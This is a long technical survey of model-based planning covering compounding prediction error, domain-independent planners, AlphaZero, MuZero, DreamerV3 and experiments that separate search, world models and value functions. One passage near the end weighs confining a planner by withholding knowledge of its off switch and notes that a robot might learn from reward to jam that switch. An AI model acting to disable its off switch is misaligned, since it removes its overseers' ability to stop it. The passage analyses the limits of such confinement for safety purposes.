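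In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robot planning with models that compress each camera image into a short list of numbers and predict how the list will change. The planner looks for actions whose predicted final list is close to that of a goal image. But two lists can be close even if the robot cannot get from one situation to the other in the time available, as might happen with two positions on opposite sides of a wall. The planner then chooses a route that the robot cannot follow. Better next-step predictions alone might not fix this, because part of the problem is that the planner measures progress by how close the lists are.

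### What the remedies change

In multi-step training, engineers train a model on sequences of its own predictions. Ordinary training measures the error on recorded states, but in a rollout the model also has to predict from its own earlier predictions, where ε may be much larger. Multi-step training reduces ε in those predicted states and leaves the real system's L unchanged. Li and colleagues trained their model this way and also trained it to estimate which situations the robot could reach in a given number of steps. On a task with a wall, the success rate rose from 52.8% to 83.6%, but this comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

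Ensembles can indicate where ε is large, though they change neither ε nor L. Engineers train several models on different samples of the data, and if the models disagree about a plan, the planner can avoid it or stop the rollout early. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable. This works less well when all the models are missing the same information. If no supervisor appears in the data, every model may confidently predict that the robot will keep running.

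Janner and colleagues limited k by running each rollout for only a few steps, starting from a state the agent had really visited. With L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, a five-step rollout has an error of at most about 0.06. Their program trained a policy on many of these rollouts and used other means, including a value function, to account for longer-term consequences. It needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and eventually did as well as the best model-free methods. The planner's reach in time therefore depends partly on the policy and value function, not only on the world model.

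An MPC controller replans at every observation, which resets e(k) to roughly zero, so errors in the robot's estimated position do not accumulate. The later steps of each plan are still unreliable. Lambert and colleagues noted in 2022 that most such controllers looked 20 to 30 steps ahead, and with L = 1.1 the bound at step 25 is 0.98. These prediction errors matter most when the first action is irreversible. If a false prediction about step 25 leads a robot to push the wrong parcel through the door, it cannot undo the mistake by replanning.

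A model can also predict ten steps at a time, so that a 50-step plan needs only five predictions. But each jump can multiply differences by up to 1.1^10, or about 2.6. If each jump also adds an error of 0.16, the ten-step error in the table, the bound is still 11.6. Coarser steps help only if the model predicts each jump more accurately than it would by taking ten small steps. With an error of 0.05 per jump, for example, the bound falls to about 3.7.

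*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposes a model that predicts each future step directly from the starting state, so it never takes its own output as input. In the paper's error bound for a plan of H steps, this reduces the multiplier on the main error term from H(H − 1)/2 to H − 1, or from 1,225 to 49 when H is 50. A second term, which depends on the amount of data, still grows with the square of H. In a simulated lunar landing task, the direct predictions were also more accurate than step-by-step ones.

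### Worst cases and agents that keep observing

All of these bounds use the worst case at every step. L is the largest stretch anywhere in the environment, even if the agent never goes where it occurs. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a robot moving on a grid with obstacles, where L is 2. If two robots stand next to each other and both try to move the same way, a wall may stop one while the other moves on, which doubles the distance between them. For a model that puts the robot one cell off in 1% of moves, the recursion gives a bound of about 10 cells on the average error after ten moves. The error would be far smaller on nearly all real routes. Errors can also cancel. With L = 1 and errors of 0.01 in random directions, the typical total after 50 steps is about 0.07, compared with the bound of 0.5.

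Janner and colleagues found that their first bound for short rollouts, taken literally, implied that the model should never be used. Their analysis supported using a model only after they had measured how well their models generalised to new policies. A planner can also choose well with inaccurate values, as long as it ranks the plans correctly. For example, an error that raises every plan's score by the same amount does not change its choice.

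The recursion limits open-loop prediction, in which an agent predicts ahead without making new observations. If the robot with L = 1.1 checks its position every five steps, the error in its estimate never exceeds 0.06, even on a journey of a thousand steps. It still needs a rough idea of the route, but that can come from a value function or a coarser model. A planner whose long rollouts are inaccurate may therefore still be able to pursue distant outcomes, and engineers have to measure how far current models can guide a plan.

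## The record of one search procedure used in many domains

Compounding error limits how far ahead a model is useful, but it has little to do with how many subjects a planner can handle. The main evidence on that question is that programmers keep reusing a few general procedures for chess, logistics, video games and robots. Only the description of the subject seems to change from one use to the next, which suggests that the model determines which subjects a planner can handle. Researchers were already arguing in the 1960s about how much credit the general procedure deserves.

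In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver, a program meant for any problem that a user could describe as a starting state, a goal and a set of operations. It compared the current state with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. If it couldn't apply that operation yet, it first tried to reach a state where it could. This method, called means-ends analysis, worked on logic exercises and on simple puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. Larger problems had too many possible combinations for the program to search.

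Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford drew a different lesson from DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of an organic molecule from its mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) credited much of the program's power to its vast chemical knowledge. *On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1970) discussed how too much generality hurts performance. Its three authors favoured a variant of the "big switch" theory, in which a general problem solver is a collection of specialists with a switch that picks the right one. They first published their slogan "knowledge is power" in the printed version, *On Generality of Problem Solving* (1971).

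Buchanan and colleagues wrote that DENDRAL used its knowledge to control the search and to make evaluations, which in a modern planner are the jobs of the policy prior and the value function. Its knowledge was therefore more than a world model in the narrow sense, and DENDRAL is evidence that a program needs knowledge of its subject, but not that the knowledge has to be in the model. In 1987, Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat described a continuum between already knowing a solution and being able to search for it. Knowledge often stores the result of an earlier search. For example, most people know about electricity without having flown a kite in a thunderstorm. They argued that little of this knowledge carries over to other domains without losing most of its power, and that general methods alone do not narrow a search enough.

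### Planners that read a description of the domain

Geffner recounts that by the 1980s, hand-written AI programs kept failing on cases their programmers had not anticipated, and many researchers turned to algorithms for well-defined classes of mathematical problem. Domain-independent planners are one result. The simplest kind, a classical planner, handles problems with a known starting state and actions whose effects are certain. Its input is a text that lists the possible relations between objects and, for each action, the conditions it requires and the relations it changes. In Blocksworld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks, one action takes block x off block y and requires x to be on y with nothing on top of x. The same planner can be given a different text that describes trucks or satellites.

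The planner calculates its own search guidance from this description. It solves an easier version of the problem, in which nothing that becomes true ever stops being true, and uses the length of that solution to estimate the distance to the goal. Suppose the warehouse robot is in the middle cell and has to press a button in the left cell and push a parcel in the right cell. The real plan takes five actions: left, press, right, right, push. In the easier version, the robot still counts as being in the middle cell after it moves left, so it needs only one move to the right, and four actions are enough. The planner estimates this distance for every state it reaches and explores the most promising states first.

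Engineers change only the description when they move such a planner to a new domain, so these planners are the clearest case of a fixed search procedure with a replaceable model. They can even be used to answer questions about other agents. To guess which of several places somebody is walking towards, a program can use a planner to find the shortest route to each place that includes the steps observed so far and the shortest route that does not. If the route without those steps is much longer, that place is a likely destination.

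Geffner also describes IW(1), a planner that can work from a simulator instead of a written description. It explores states in order of their distance from the start and discards any state that makes no feature true for the first time. The number of states it explores therefore grows only in proportion to the number of features. For Atari games, the features can be each possible value of each of the console's 128 bytes of memory, 32,768 in all. IW(1) played about as well as DQN, a model-free learning program. IW(1) needed no training, but one version searched for half a second before each move, whereas DQN reacted quickly after long training.

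A planner can fail even with a correct description of the domain. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) ran LAMA, a widely used domain-independent planner, on ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 90 problems in each. LAMA solved 62.5% of the problems overall, including every problem about satellites but only 13% of those about robots painting floor tiles. The model was exact in all ten domains, so these failures came from the search and its guidance. In the hardest problem of one domain, the planner must choose among more than 46 million possible first actions.

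### Programs that read the rules of a game

General game playing applies the same idea to games. The program receives the rules of a game in a formal language and has to play without a programmer's help. In *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) connected Ludii to Polygames. Ludii already contained more than 500 games written in one such language, and Polygames combines Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks that learn from self-play.

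Soemers and colleagues point out that such training and search algorithms are not specific to any game. For each game, however, programmers normally write a program that applies the rules, decide which features of a position the network receives, and list the possible actions so that the network has a separate output for each. The connection to Ludii automates all three tasks. For example, it lays out the shogi board and the captured pieces beside it on a single grid. Ludii represents even rock-paper-scissors as a board game, with two cells on which the players place their choices.

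The network still has to learn each game by playing it. Some of Polygames' networks can train on a 13 × 13 board and play on a 19 × 19 one, though the game is the same. Written rules let the program attempt any of the 500 games, but how well it plays also depends on training.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known example of one search procedure mastering several games. It played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same kind of tree search and network architecture. *Learning to Play* notes that it beat the strongest program in each game, and that earlier champions at chess and shogi had relied on heuristics hand-made for those games. AlphaZero learned its value function and policy prior by playing against itself. It used the rules it was given to predict the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game.

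MuZero replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested it on chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari games in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On Atari, its median score was 2,041%, a record at the time, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. MuZero still needed the real game to generate its experience and to supply the list of legal moves in the current position.

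The designers made many smaller changes between domains. MuZero simulated 800 continuations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, where there are fewer actions. It encoded a move as one grid of numbers in Go, eight in chess and eleven in shogi. The network received the last eight positions in Go and shogi, but the last hundred in chess, so that it could predict draws correctly. In Atari it received the last 32 screens and actions. Atari also used a different measure of prediction error, because the one for board games was less stable with Atari's widely varying scores.

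In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced DreamerV3 and trained it on a far wider range of tasks, over 150 from eight sets of benchmarks, including Atari, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and the building game Minecraft. They kept the learning rate and nearly all the other settings the same, but used a network of 12 million parameters for the two sets of control tasks and 200 million for the rest, and varied the amount of training per step of experience by a factor of 32. DreamerV3 beat specialised methods on most of the benchmarks.

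DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a specially designed series of easier tasks. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, but by the end they were finding them in only 0.4% of episodes. The researchers gave the agents one point for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, such as a wooden pickaxe and a furnace, so the scoring contained some knowledge of the route. They also changed how the program broke blocks and jumped, because both normally require holding a key down.

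| | AlphaZero | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Chess, shogi, Go | The same games and 57 Atari games | 8 sets of benchmarks, over 150 tasks |
| What stayed fixed | Tree search, network architecture, training by self-play | Basic tree search, most of the architecture and training method | Architecture, training method, nearly all settings |
| World model | Programmed rules of each game | Learned separately for each game | Learned separately for each task |
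| Value function and policy | Learned separately for each game | Learned separately for each game | Learned separately for each task |
| Actions | Encoded differently for each game | One encoding per board game, one for all of Atari | Discrete or continuous, depending on the task |
| Reward | Win, draw or loss | Win, draw or loss; points in Atari | Set by each benchmark |
| Search before each action | 800 simulations | 800 simulations, or 50 in Atari | None |

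### What else changed between domains

The table fits equally well with the claim that the model determines which domains a planner can handle and the claim that learned guidance does. The search stayed roughly the same across domains, but the value function and the policy changed whenever the model did. *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. If somebody gave AlphaZero the rules of Go but left it with the value function and policy it learned for chess, it would have a perfect model and its usual search, and would probably still play badly.

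AlphaZero's match against the chess program Stockfish suggests how much this guidance helps. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. Both programs had the exact rules of chess, so a better world model cannot explain the result. AlphaZero's learned assessment of positions probably explains much of it, although the two programs also used different search procedures and ran on different hardware.

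In MuZero the parts are harder to separate, because it trains a single system to predict rewards, values and good actions together. What its model learns also depends on how the program explores, since it trains on games it plays with its current policy and search. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a long sequence of jumps and climbs before the first points, MuZero scored 0, while a human tester scored 4,753 and the model-free program R2D2 scored 2,061. MuZero probably encountered too few rewards in training for its model to learn to predict them, so the model may have failed because of poor exploration.

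DreamerV3 chooses each action directly from a trained policy, without searching. It learns that policy and a value function during training, from rollouts of about 15 steps. The procedure that Hafner and colleagues reused across 150 tasks is therefore a way of learning a policy, and its success is only indirect evidence about planners that search before acting.

DreamerV3 benefits from its world model, but part of that benefit may come from better perception rather than from predicting the future. The network that chooses actions receives the model's internal state as its view of the world. In tests by Hafner and colleagues on 14 tasks, performance depended mainly on training the model to reconstruct what the program observed, and much less on training it to predict rewards and values.

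Model-free algorithms, which have no world model, also work across many domains. Hafner and colleagues ran PPO, a standard one, on the same benchmarks as DreamerV3, using one group of settings. PPO did worse than DreamerV3 in every domain, but still averaged about 5 of the 12 Minecraft points, compared with DreamerV3's 9. On Atari, the model-free algorithm R2D2 had a median score of 1,921%, close to MuZero's 2,041%, although it used nearly twice as much experience. The reuse of MuZero with a new model for each game therefore doesn't prove that the model sets the reach, because by the same reasoning the reuse of PPO with a new policy for each task would prove that the policy does.

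The search procedure did not stay completely fixed either. AlphaZero's search was suited to two-player games with a result of win, draw or loss. It chooses which branch to follow by adding the branch's average value to a bonus based on the policy prior. Atari scores can run into the hundreds of thousands, which would make the bonus negligible. MuZero therefore rescales each value Q to

(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min),

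where Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest values found so far in the search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues also had to allow for games with one player and for rewards before the end.

Some domains required larger changes. MuZero's tree has a branch for each possible action, which is impossible for a robot motor whose force can take any value in a range. A later variant, Sampled MuZero, considers only a sample of actions at each point. MuZero's model also predicts a single outcome for each action, so it can't represent a dice roll. Stochastic MuZero adds branches for chance events to both the model and the tree, which lets it play backgammon. Schrittwieser and colleagues say their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

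The reuse of these procedures shows that search alone is not enough, because every system needed a set of rules, a learned model or a trained policy specific to the domain before it could do well there. Whether a model alone is enough remains unclear, since the other parts of the learning systems changed too. The planners that calculate guidance from a written description come closest to separating the model's effect from that of the other parts. They needed only a new description to attempt problems in a new domain, but LAMA's results show how often they may fail to solve them.

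### Search guidance that works on larger problems

Retraining the guidance for every new problem would be less of a limitation if it carried over from one problem to another. Aichmüller and colleagues trained a neural network to guide search on small problems and tested it on much larger ones in the same domain. Their program keeps a list of actions that it could explore next, each from a state it has already reached, and picks the one with the highest score

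f(s, a) = g(s) + 2Q(s, a).

Here g(s) is minus the number of steps taken to reach state s, and Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of minus the number of steps still needed after the program takes action a there. The factor of 2 gives the estimate more weight than the distance already covered. The program uses every solution it finds as training data, which improves Q and makes the next search more efficient. The network's input is the relations between objects instead of a fixed-size picture, so it can handle any number of objects.

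In Blocksworld, the program trained on problems with at most 29 blocks and then solved all 90 test problems, which had up to 488 blocks. It took the action with the highest Q at each step, without searching. LAMA solved 61% of the same problems. Aichmüller and colleagues also trained a version that combined the same network architecture with an AlphaZero-style tree search, and it solved 31%. All three programs had an exact model of Blocksworld, so the differences came from the search and the guidance. The AlphaZero-style version solved no problems in six of the ten domains. Aichmüller and colleagues acknowledge that a larger search budget and recent improvements to AlphaZero might have helped it.

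Adding search at test time raised the share of competition problems solved in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from 14% to 32%, but lowered it in Blocksworld from 100% to 79%. The network was better at ranking the actions available in one state than at comparing states in different parts of the search. On large problems, the program could therefore use up its limit of 10,000 search steps before reaching the goal.

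The search can also prevent a program from learning guidance. On a sliding-tile puzzle with 24 tiles, the program never found a solution during training, so it had no successful examples to learn from and solved none of the 1,000 test problems. Two earlier programs, which increased their search budgets after each failure in training, eventually found solutions to learn from and solved all 1,000.

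The guidance does not transfer between domains, because the network has a separate component for each type of relation in the description. Aichmüller and colleagues had this problem even within PushWorld, a puzzle similar to Sokoban. They trained the program on the easiest level and tested it on the next, but had to exclude five of the 68 harder problems because these used a type of relation absent from training. The network needs new training to handle a new relation, whereas a planner such as LAMA can use one as soon as somebody writes it into the description.

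## Experiments that change the search and the model separately

MuZero's model, value function and policy all changed together from one game to the next, so its results across games cannot show which mattered most. Researchers can separate their effects by giving a trained planner more search with the same model, switching the search off, or replacing a learned model with a perfect simulator.

### More search with the same model

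Schrittwieser and colleagues varied how long the fully trained MuZero searched before each move. In Go, it had searched for about 0.1 seconds per move during training, and it played far better when given more time. Kahn (2020), in *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I*, compares the gain from searching for 50 seconds instead of 0.1 to the gap between a strong amateur and a strong professional.

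MuZero also kept up with AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules, at thinking times of up to 10 seconds. Over that range, its learned model was about as useful as the real rules, although it had trained on rollouts of only five steps. According to the DeepMind team's poster, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi*, play remained stable when the search looked three times as far ahead as in training, and the predictions began to degrade only in very long searches. In the Go forum discussion *MuZero beats AlphaZero*, lightvector expected AlphaZero to pull further ahead at longer thinking times, because MuZero's internal representation of the board gets less accurate with every imagined move.

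Extra search helped much less in Atari. MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move, and its average score rose slightly as simulations increased to about 100, then levelled off. It already played well with a single simulation, when it took moves straight from the policy.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. If the first explanation is right, the world model limited the search, and a more accurate one would make search more useful. If the second is right, search had little left to add, however good the model.

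### Removing the search from MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested MuZero on eight tasks. Five were games, namely Ms. Pacman and Hero on Atari, a simplified Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9 × 9 board. The other three were to swing a simulated double pendulum upright (Acrobot), make a simulated cheetah run, and make a simulated humanoid stand up.

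MuZero normally uses search in three ways. It trains its policy to imitate its search results, chooses moves by search while gathering experience, and searches before each move after training. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions without some of these uses and scored each on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

| Policy learns from deep search | Search chooses moves in training | Search chooses moves after training | Median score |
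|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

The version in the first row still looked one step ahead when it computed what its policy should learn, so it was not quite model-free. Most of the benefit of search came during training. A program trained with search lost only about a tenth of its score on the median task when it stopped looking ahead.

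The two exceptions were Acrobot, where the score without search after training fell to 32.6, and Go, where it fell to 55.5. In Go, MuZero without this search won 40% of games against a strong amateur-level program, compared with 72% for the full MuZero.

When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, the policy still became reasonably strong, even in Sokoban and Go. Most of the tasks therefore seem to require little long-range planning, at least once the program has a value function to judge the states two steps ahead. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments may not fully test an agent's ability to reason.

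They also varied the amount of search after training on every task except Go. The usual amount of search raised the score by 7.4 points over no search. With 625 simulations per move, several times the usual number, the score was 4.7 points below the full MuZero's normal result. Compounding errors in the model are one possible reason.

### A perfect simulator in place of the learned model

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether model errors were responsible by letting the trained programs search with the real game or physics simulator instead of the learned model. If the model had been the main limit, the scores should have risen sharply. The median gain was only about 2 points, whether the program used 25, 125 or 625 simulations.

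In Ms. Pacman, by contrast, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations, which supports the view that an inaccurate model was limiting MuZero in at least some Atari games. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the simulator contains information that the player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. In Hero, the other Atari game tested, more search with the simulator made no clear difference.

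The small median gain is partly a ceiling effect. For example, the full MuZero solved 97% of the Sokoban puzzles, so a better model could hardly have improved that result.

In a second test, Hamrick and colleagues kept the perfect simulator but replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and tries all the moves at one depth before going deeper. Performance fell sharply with any amount of this search. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and pick the state with the highest estimated value. Choosing actions this way did much worse than following the policy without searching.

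The simulator predicted all of those states correctly, so the errors must have come from the value function. MuZero had learned its value function mostly from games in which it made sensible moves, and the estimates were unreliable for positions that follow strange moves. Breadth-first search visits all of those positions, and choosing the position with the highest value favours those that the function overrates. A search procedure can be domain-general and still work only with a value function that suits it.

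### Why a perfect model did not solve new mazes

Hamrick and colleagues then tested whether search could help a program in unfamiliar mazes. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested it on new ones, including a hand-made maze in a different style. With the learned model, more search raised the score very slightly up to 125 simulations, then the score fell sharply. With the simulator, search helped more, especially for programs trained on few mazes, and the score did not start to fall until 3,125 simulations. But even with the simulator, the score levelled off far below that of a program trained on the kind of maze being tested.

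The simulator modeled the new maze perfectly, so search could in principle have found a good route, but it could not reach the end of the game. Minipacman has five actions, so a complete tree of only five moves contains 3,905 positions, more than the largest search could visit. The program therefore depended on its policy and value function, which were both trained on a handful of other mazes. If the value function overrates a corridor that reaches a dead end ten moves later, the program will enter it even if it predicts the next five moves accurately.

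Hamrick and colleagues point out a puzzle for anyone who expects models to be the key to generalisation. A perfect model helps only a little in a new setting if the value function and policy don't work there. If they do work, it is unclear why the program needs a model.

MuZero's learned model is unusual because it predicts only rewards, values and good moves, so findings about it may not apply to other models. DeepMind (2020) explains the design by saying that knowing an umbrella keeps you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops. Hamrick and colleagues therefore retrained some versions with a model that also had to reproduce what the program observed. The model became slightly more accurate, but search contributed about as much to learning and acting as before.

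### When random search misses the only good path

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) argue that it is misplaced to treat model errors as the main hazard for a planner. Many engineers still do. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for instance, describes these errors as particularly problematic once a learned model is used within an optimisation process. Chang, Henaff and colleagues begin with an example where the model has no errors.

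An agent starts at one end of a chain of states, and the only reward is at the other end. One of its A actions moves it a step along the chain, and every other action sends it to a dead end it can never leave. The planner has a perfect model and a perfect value function. It draws m random sequences of n actions, rolls each one out, and picks the one with the highest score. Any sequence that enters the dead end scores zero, so the planner succeeds only if at least one sequence stays on the chain.

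A random action is the right one with probability 1/A, so a sequence of n actions is right throughout with probability 1/A^n. It goes wrong somewhere with probability 1 − 1/A^n, and all m sequences go wrong with probability (1 − 1/A^n)^m. The planner's chance of finding a good sequence is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/A^n)^m.

With ten actions and a thousand sequences, the chance is 0.63 at a depth of three steps. It drops to about 0.10 at four steps, 0.01 at five, and one in ten million at ten.

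The binary tree that Kearns, Mansour and Ng used to show how much computation search requires also has one reward among many paths, but their planner had no value function. In the chain, the planner has a perfect value function but consults it only at the end of each sequence. If it looked one step ahead, it would find the only action that leads to a state with positive value, and it would reach the reward by repeating this at every step. Looking further ahead makes this planner worse, even though all its predictions are correct.

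The example applies to blind sampling, and a more careful search would avoid the problem. A program that checked the value after every action could discard the nine dead ends at each step and plan ten steps with only 100 evaluations. A policy prior would also help. If it suggested the right action half the time, on average one in 1,024 ten-action sequences would be entirely right, and a thousand samples would have a 62% chance of including one. Practical systems draw some of their samples from a policy. Chang and colleagues think the same difficulty returns at longer horizons when the policy is imperfect or the task needs a precise sequence of actions, and that this is one reason such systems often look only three steps ahead.

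### The same search with opposite results

Chang and colleagues next compared two learning systems for controlling simulated bodies. TD-MPC2 learns a model and plans three steps ahead with MPC, using a value function to score the last state. MR.Q also learns to predict the next state, but only to improve its internal description of the situation. It chooses actions directly with a policy. Because the two systems have similar networks and training objectives, the researchers could add the same MPC procedure to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2.

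Adding search made MR.Q worse on 16 of the 17 tasks. TD-MPC2 did better with search on 11 of the 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies. Differences in model accuracy don't explain this, because MR.Q's predictions over the three steps were more accurate on 13 of the 17 tasks. On a task where a two-legged walker had to run, the two systems predicted the total reward of a plan about equally well, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 263 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 158, on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

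The contrast is less clean on the other five tasks, which come from the Gym benchmark. There, search harmed TD-MPC2 on four.

Chang and colleagues trace the harm to overestimated values. Both systems train their value function with a target of the form

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and π(s′) is the action that the policy would take there. When the policy also controls the body, it tries out the actions it prefers, and bad results correct any estimate that was too high. When search controls the body, it often does something else. The training targets still include the policy's preferred actions, but the system has little experience of them.

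Overestimates then build up, because the policy learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and the estimates have random errors with a typical size of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.5 on average, so the policy will prefer an action overestimated by about 1.5. That estimate then enters the targets for earlier states. The search also uses the inflated values to score the end of each rollout.

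The measurements fit this explanation. Adding search to MR.Q caused large overestimates on nearly every task, and the one task where search helped had the smallest overestimate. TD-MPC2's overestimates were lower overall, but they were high on the tasks where it did better without search.

Using search to compute the targets would remove the mismatch, but with the standard settings it would multiply the number of searches by 256. Chang and colleagues instead trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, both in the targets and when scoring plans. The functions are likely to disagree most about unfamiliar actions, so taking the lowest estimate mainly penalises those actions. The researchers called the resulting system MRS.Q and tested it on over 50 tasks with the same settings throughout.

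| Benchmark | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 | 0.41 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

The Gym scores are relative to an older model-free algorithm's, and the others are in thousands of points. Search became clearly useful on the humanoid tasks and slightly useful on Gym. On the Control Suite, MR.Q without search still did a little better. MRS.Q includes a few other small changes, but the extra value functions matter a great deal, since using two instead of ten lowered its score by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid tasks with hands.

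This is good evidence that a value function can limit a planner whose model is adequate, but it does not show that model errors are harmless in general. MRS.Q looks only three steps ahead, so model errors have little chance to compound. A planner that relied on its model for fifty steps could well be limited by the model instead.

### Value functions and policies as a separate limit

In most of these experiments, neither the world model nor the search procedure limited the planner. Planners with a perfect simulator and plenty of search still failed in the new mazes because their value functions and policies had been learned on other mazes. Value functions and policies contain knowledge of the domain, as a world model does, but they do not predict the next state.

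Value functions also limit which goals a planner can pursue. Suppose the warehouse manager now wants the parcels sorted by weight instead of pushed through the door. The robot's world model is still correct, and if it includes weights, a search can use it for the new goal immediately. The robot's value function is useless for this goal because it estimates how many parcels will go through the door. So a planner that depends heavily on its value function can pursue only goals similar to those it trained on, even if its model covers much more. With enough computation, the planner could search to the end of every plan and wouldn't need a value function. Because computation is scarce, how much the value function limits the planner depends on how far it can search without one.

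Someone who wants to confine a planner by restricting its model could reply that the basic idea still holds if engineers withhold knowledge of off switches from the value function and the policy as well as from the model. A robot with no information about its off switch in any of these parts could not deliberately try to jam it.

This reply has some force, and it explains the maze results well, because those planners lacked experience of similar mazes. But it makes confinement harder. Engineers can restrict a model by choosing its training data, but a value function and a policy also learn from whatever earns reward during practice, which could include jamming the switch. Deleting the subject from the model afterwards may also come too late. MuZero kept about 90% of its score on the median task when it stopped looking ahead, because its policy had already learned much of what search had found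 with the model.

The reply also doesn't explain every failure. In the chain, the planner had all the relevant knowledge and still missed the reward. MRS.Q improved on MR.Q with search mainly by handling its value estimates more cautiously, without any new information about the bodies it controlled.

These experiments measured how well a planner did at a task its model already covered. None removed a subject from the model to see whether the planner could still aim at it, so none tested confinement directly. All of them took place in games or simulated control, where the program can practise a single task for millions of steps with a clearly defined reward. Those are good conditions for learning a value function and a policy that make search almost unnecessary. A planner facing an unfamiliar goal would have less practice to draw on, so it would probably depend more on its search and its model.

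## How far ahead current learned models can guide a plan

A robot given an unfamiliar goal usually has no value function for it, so many recent planners score a rollout by how closely it resembles a picture of the goal. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how far ahead a learned model can guide this kind of planning.

Alrasheed and colleagues built their models on five existing encoders, which are networks that turn camera images into lists of numbers. V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1 and VideoMAEv2 were trained on video, VideoPrism on video with text, and DINOv2 on still images. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a small network on top of each to predict how the numbers change after an action. They tested the models mainly in Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm opens doors, turns dials and pushes objects. Their main experiments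 covered sixteen Meta-World tasks, three of which were not used in training.

### The plannable range

The researchers took moments from successful expert demonstrations and compared the expert's next five control steps with 100 random sequences of the same length. The model rolled out each sequence towards a target image from later in the demonstration. The sequence's score was the smallest of the five distances

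1 − cos(ẑ_k, z), for k = 1 to 5,

where ẑ_k is the predicted list of numbers after k steps and z is the list for the target image. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a low score means that the rollout came close to the target at some point. The plannable range is the largest tested distance to the target at which, on average, no more than 10 of the 100 random sequences beat the expert's.

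The range was ten control steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2, and five for the other three encoders. The experts needed between 16 and 53 steps to finish the sixteen tasks, typically about 33. Alrasheed and colleagues measured the range on only four tasks, all involving doors and drawers. The limit of 10 is somewhat arbitrary, but with a limit of 5 or 20, no encoder's range exceeded twenty steps. On recordings of a real robot, the range was between zero and five recorded frames. Those frames are timed differently from Meta-World's control steps, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

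### Why a perfect simulator also failed

Several results count against compounding error as the explanation for such a short range. A predictor 81 times as large made more accurate predictions, yet its range was still ten steps. Training V-JEPA 2.1's predictor on five steps of its own predictions, instead of one, extended the range from five steps to ten, but training on twenty did not extend it further.

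Only a longer rollout extended the range beyond ten steps. When the model predicted twenty steps instead of five, it ranked the expert's action sequence above all 100 random ones for a target twenty steps away. The ranking should have got worse if compounding error had been the main limit. Random actions are easy to beat, so the researchers also compared the expert's actions with altered copies of them. Thirty steps ahead, the model still reliably ranked the expert's actions above moderately altered copies, but not above slightly altered ones.

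Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, and let the planner control the arm. The planner used MPC with five-step rollouts, and the target stayed a fixed number of steps ahead along an expert's route. With the target five steps ahead, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes using the simulator and 76% using the learned model. With the target twenty steps ahead, it succeeded in 41% using the simulator and 40% using the learned model. Perfect predictions therefore raised the success rate by 16 percentage points for the near target and by about one for the distant target.

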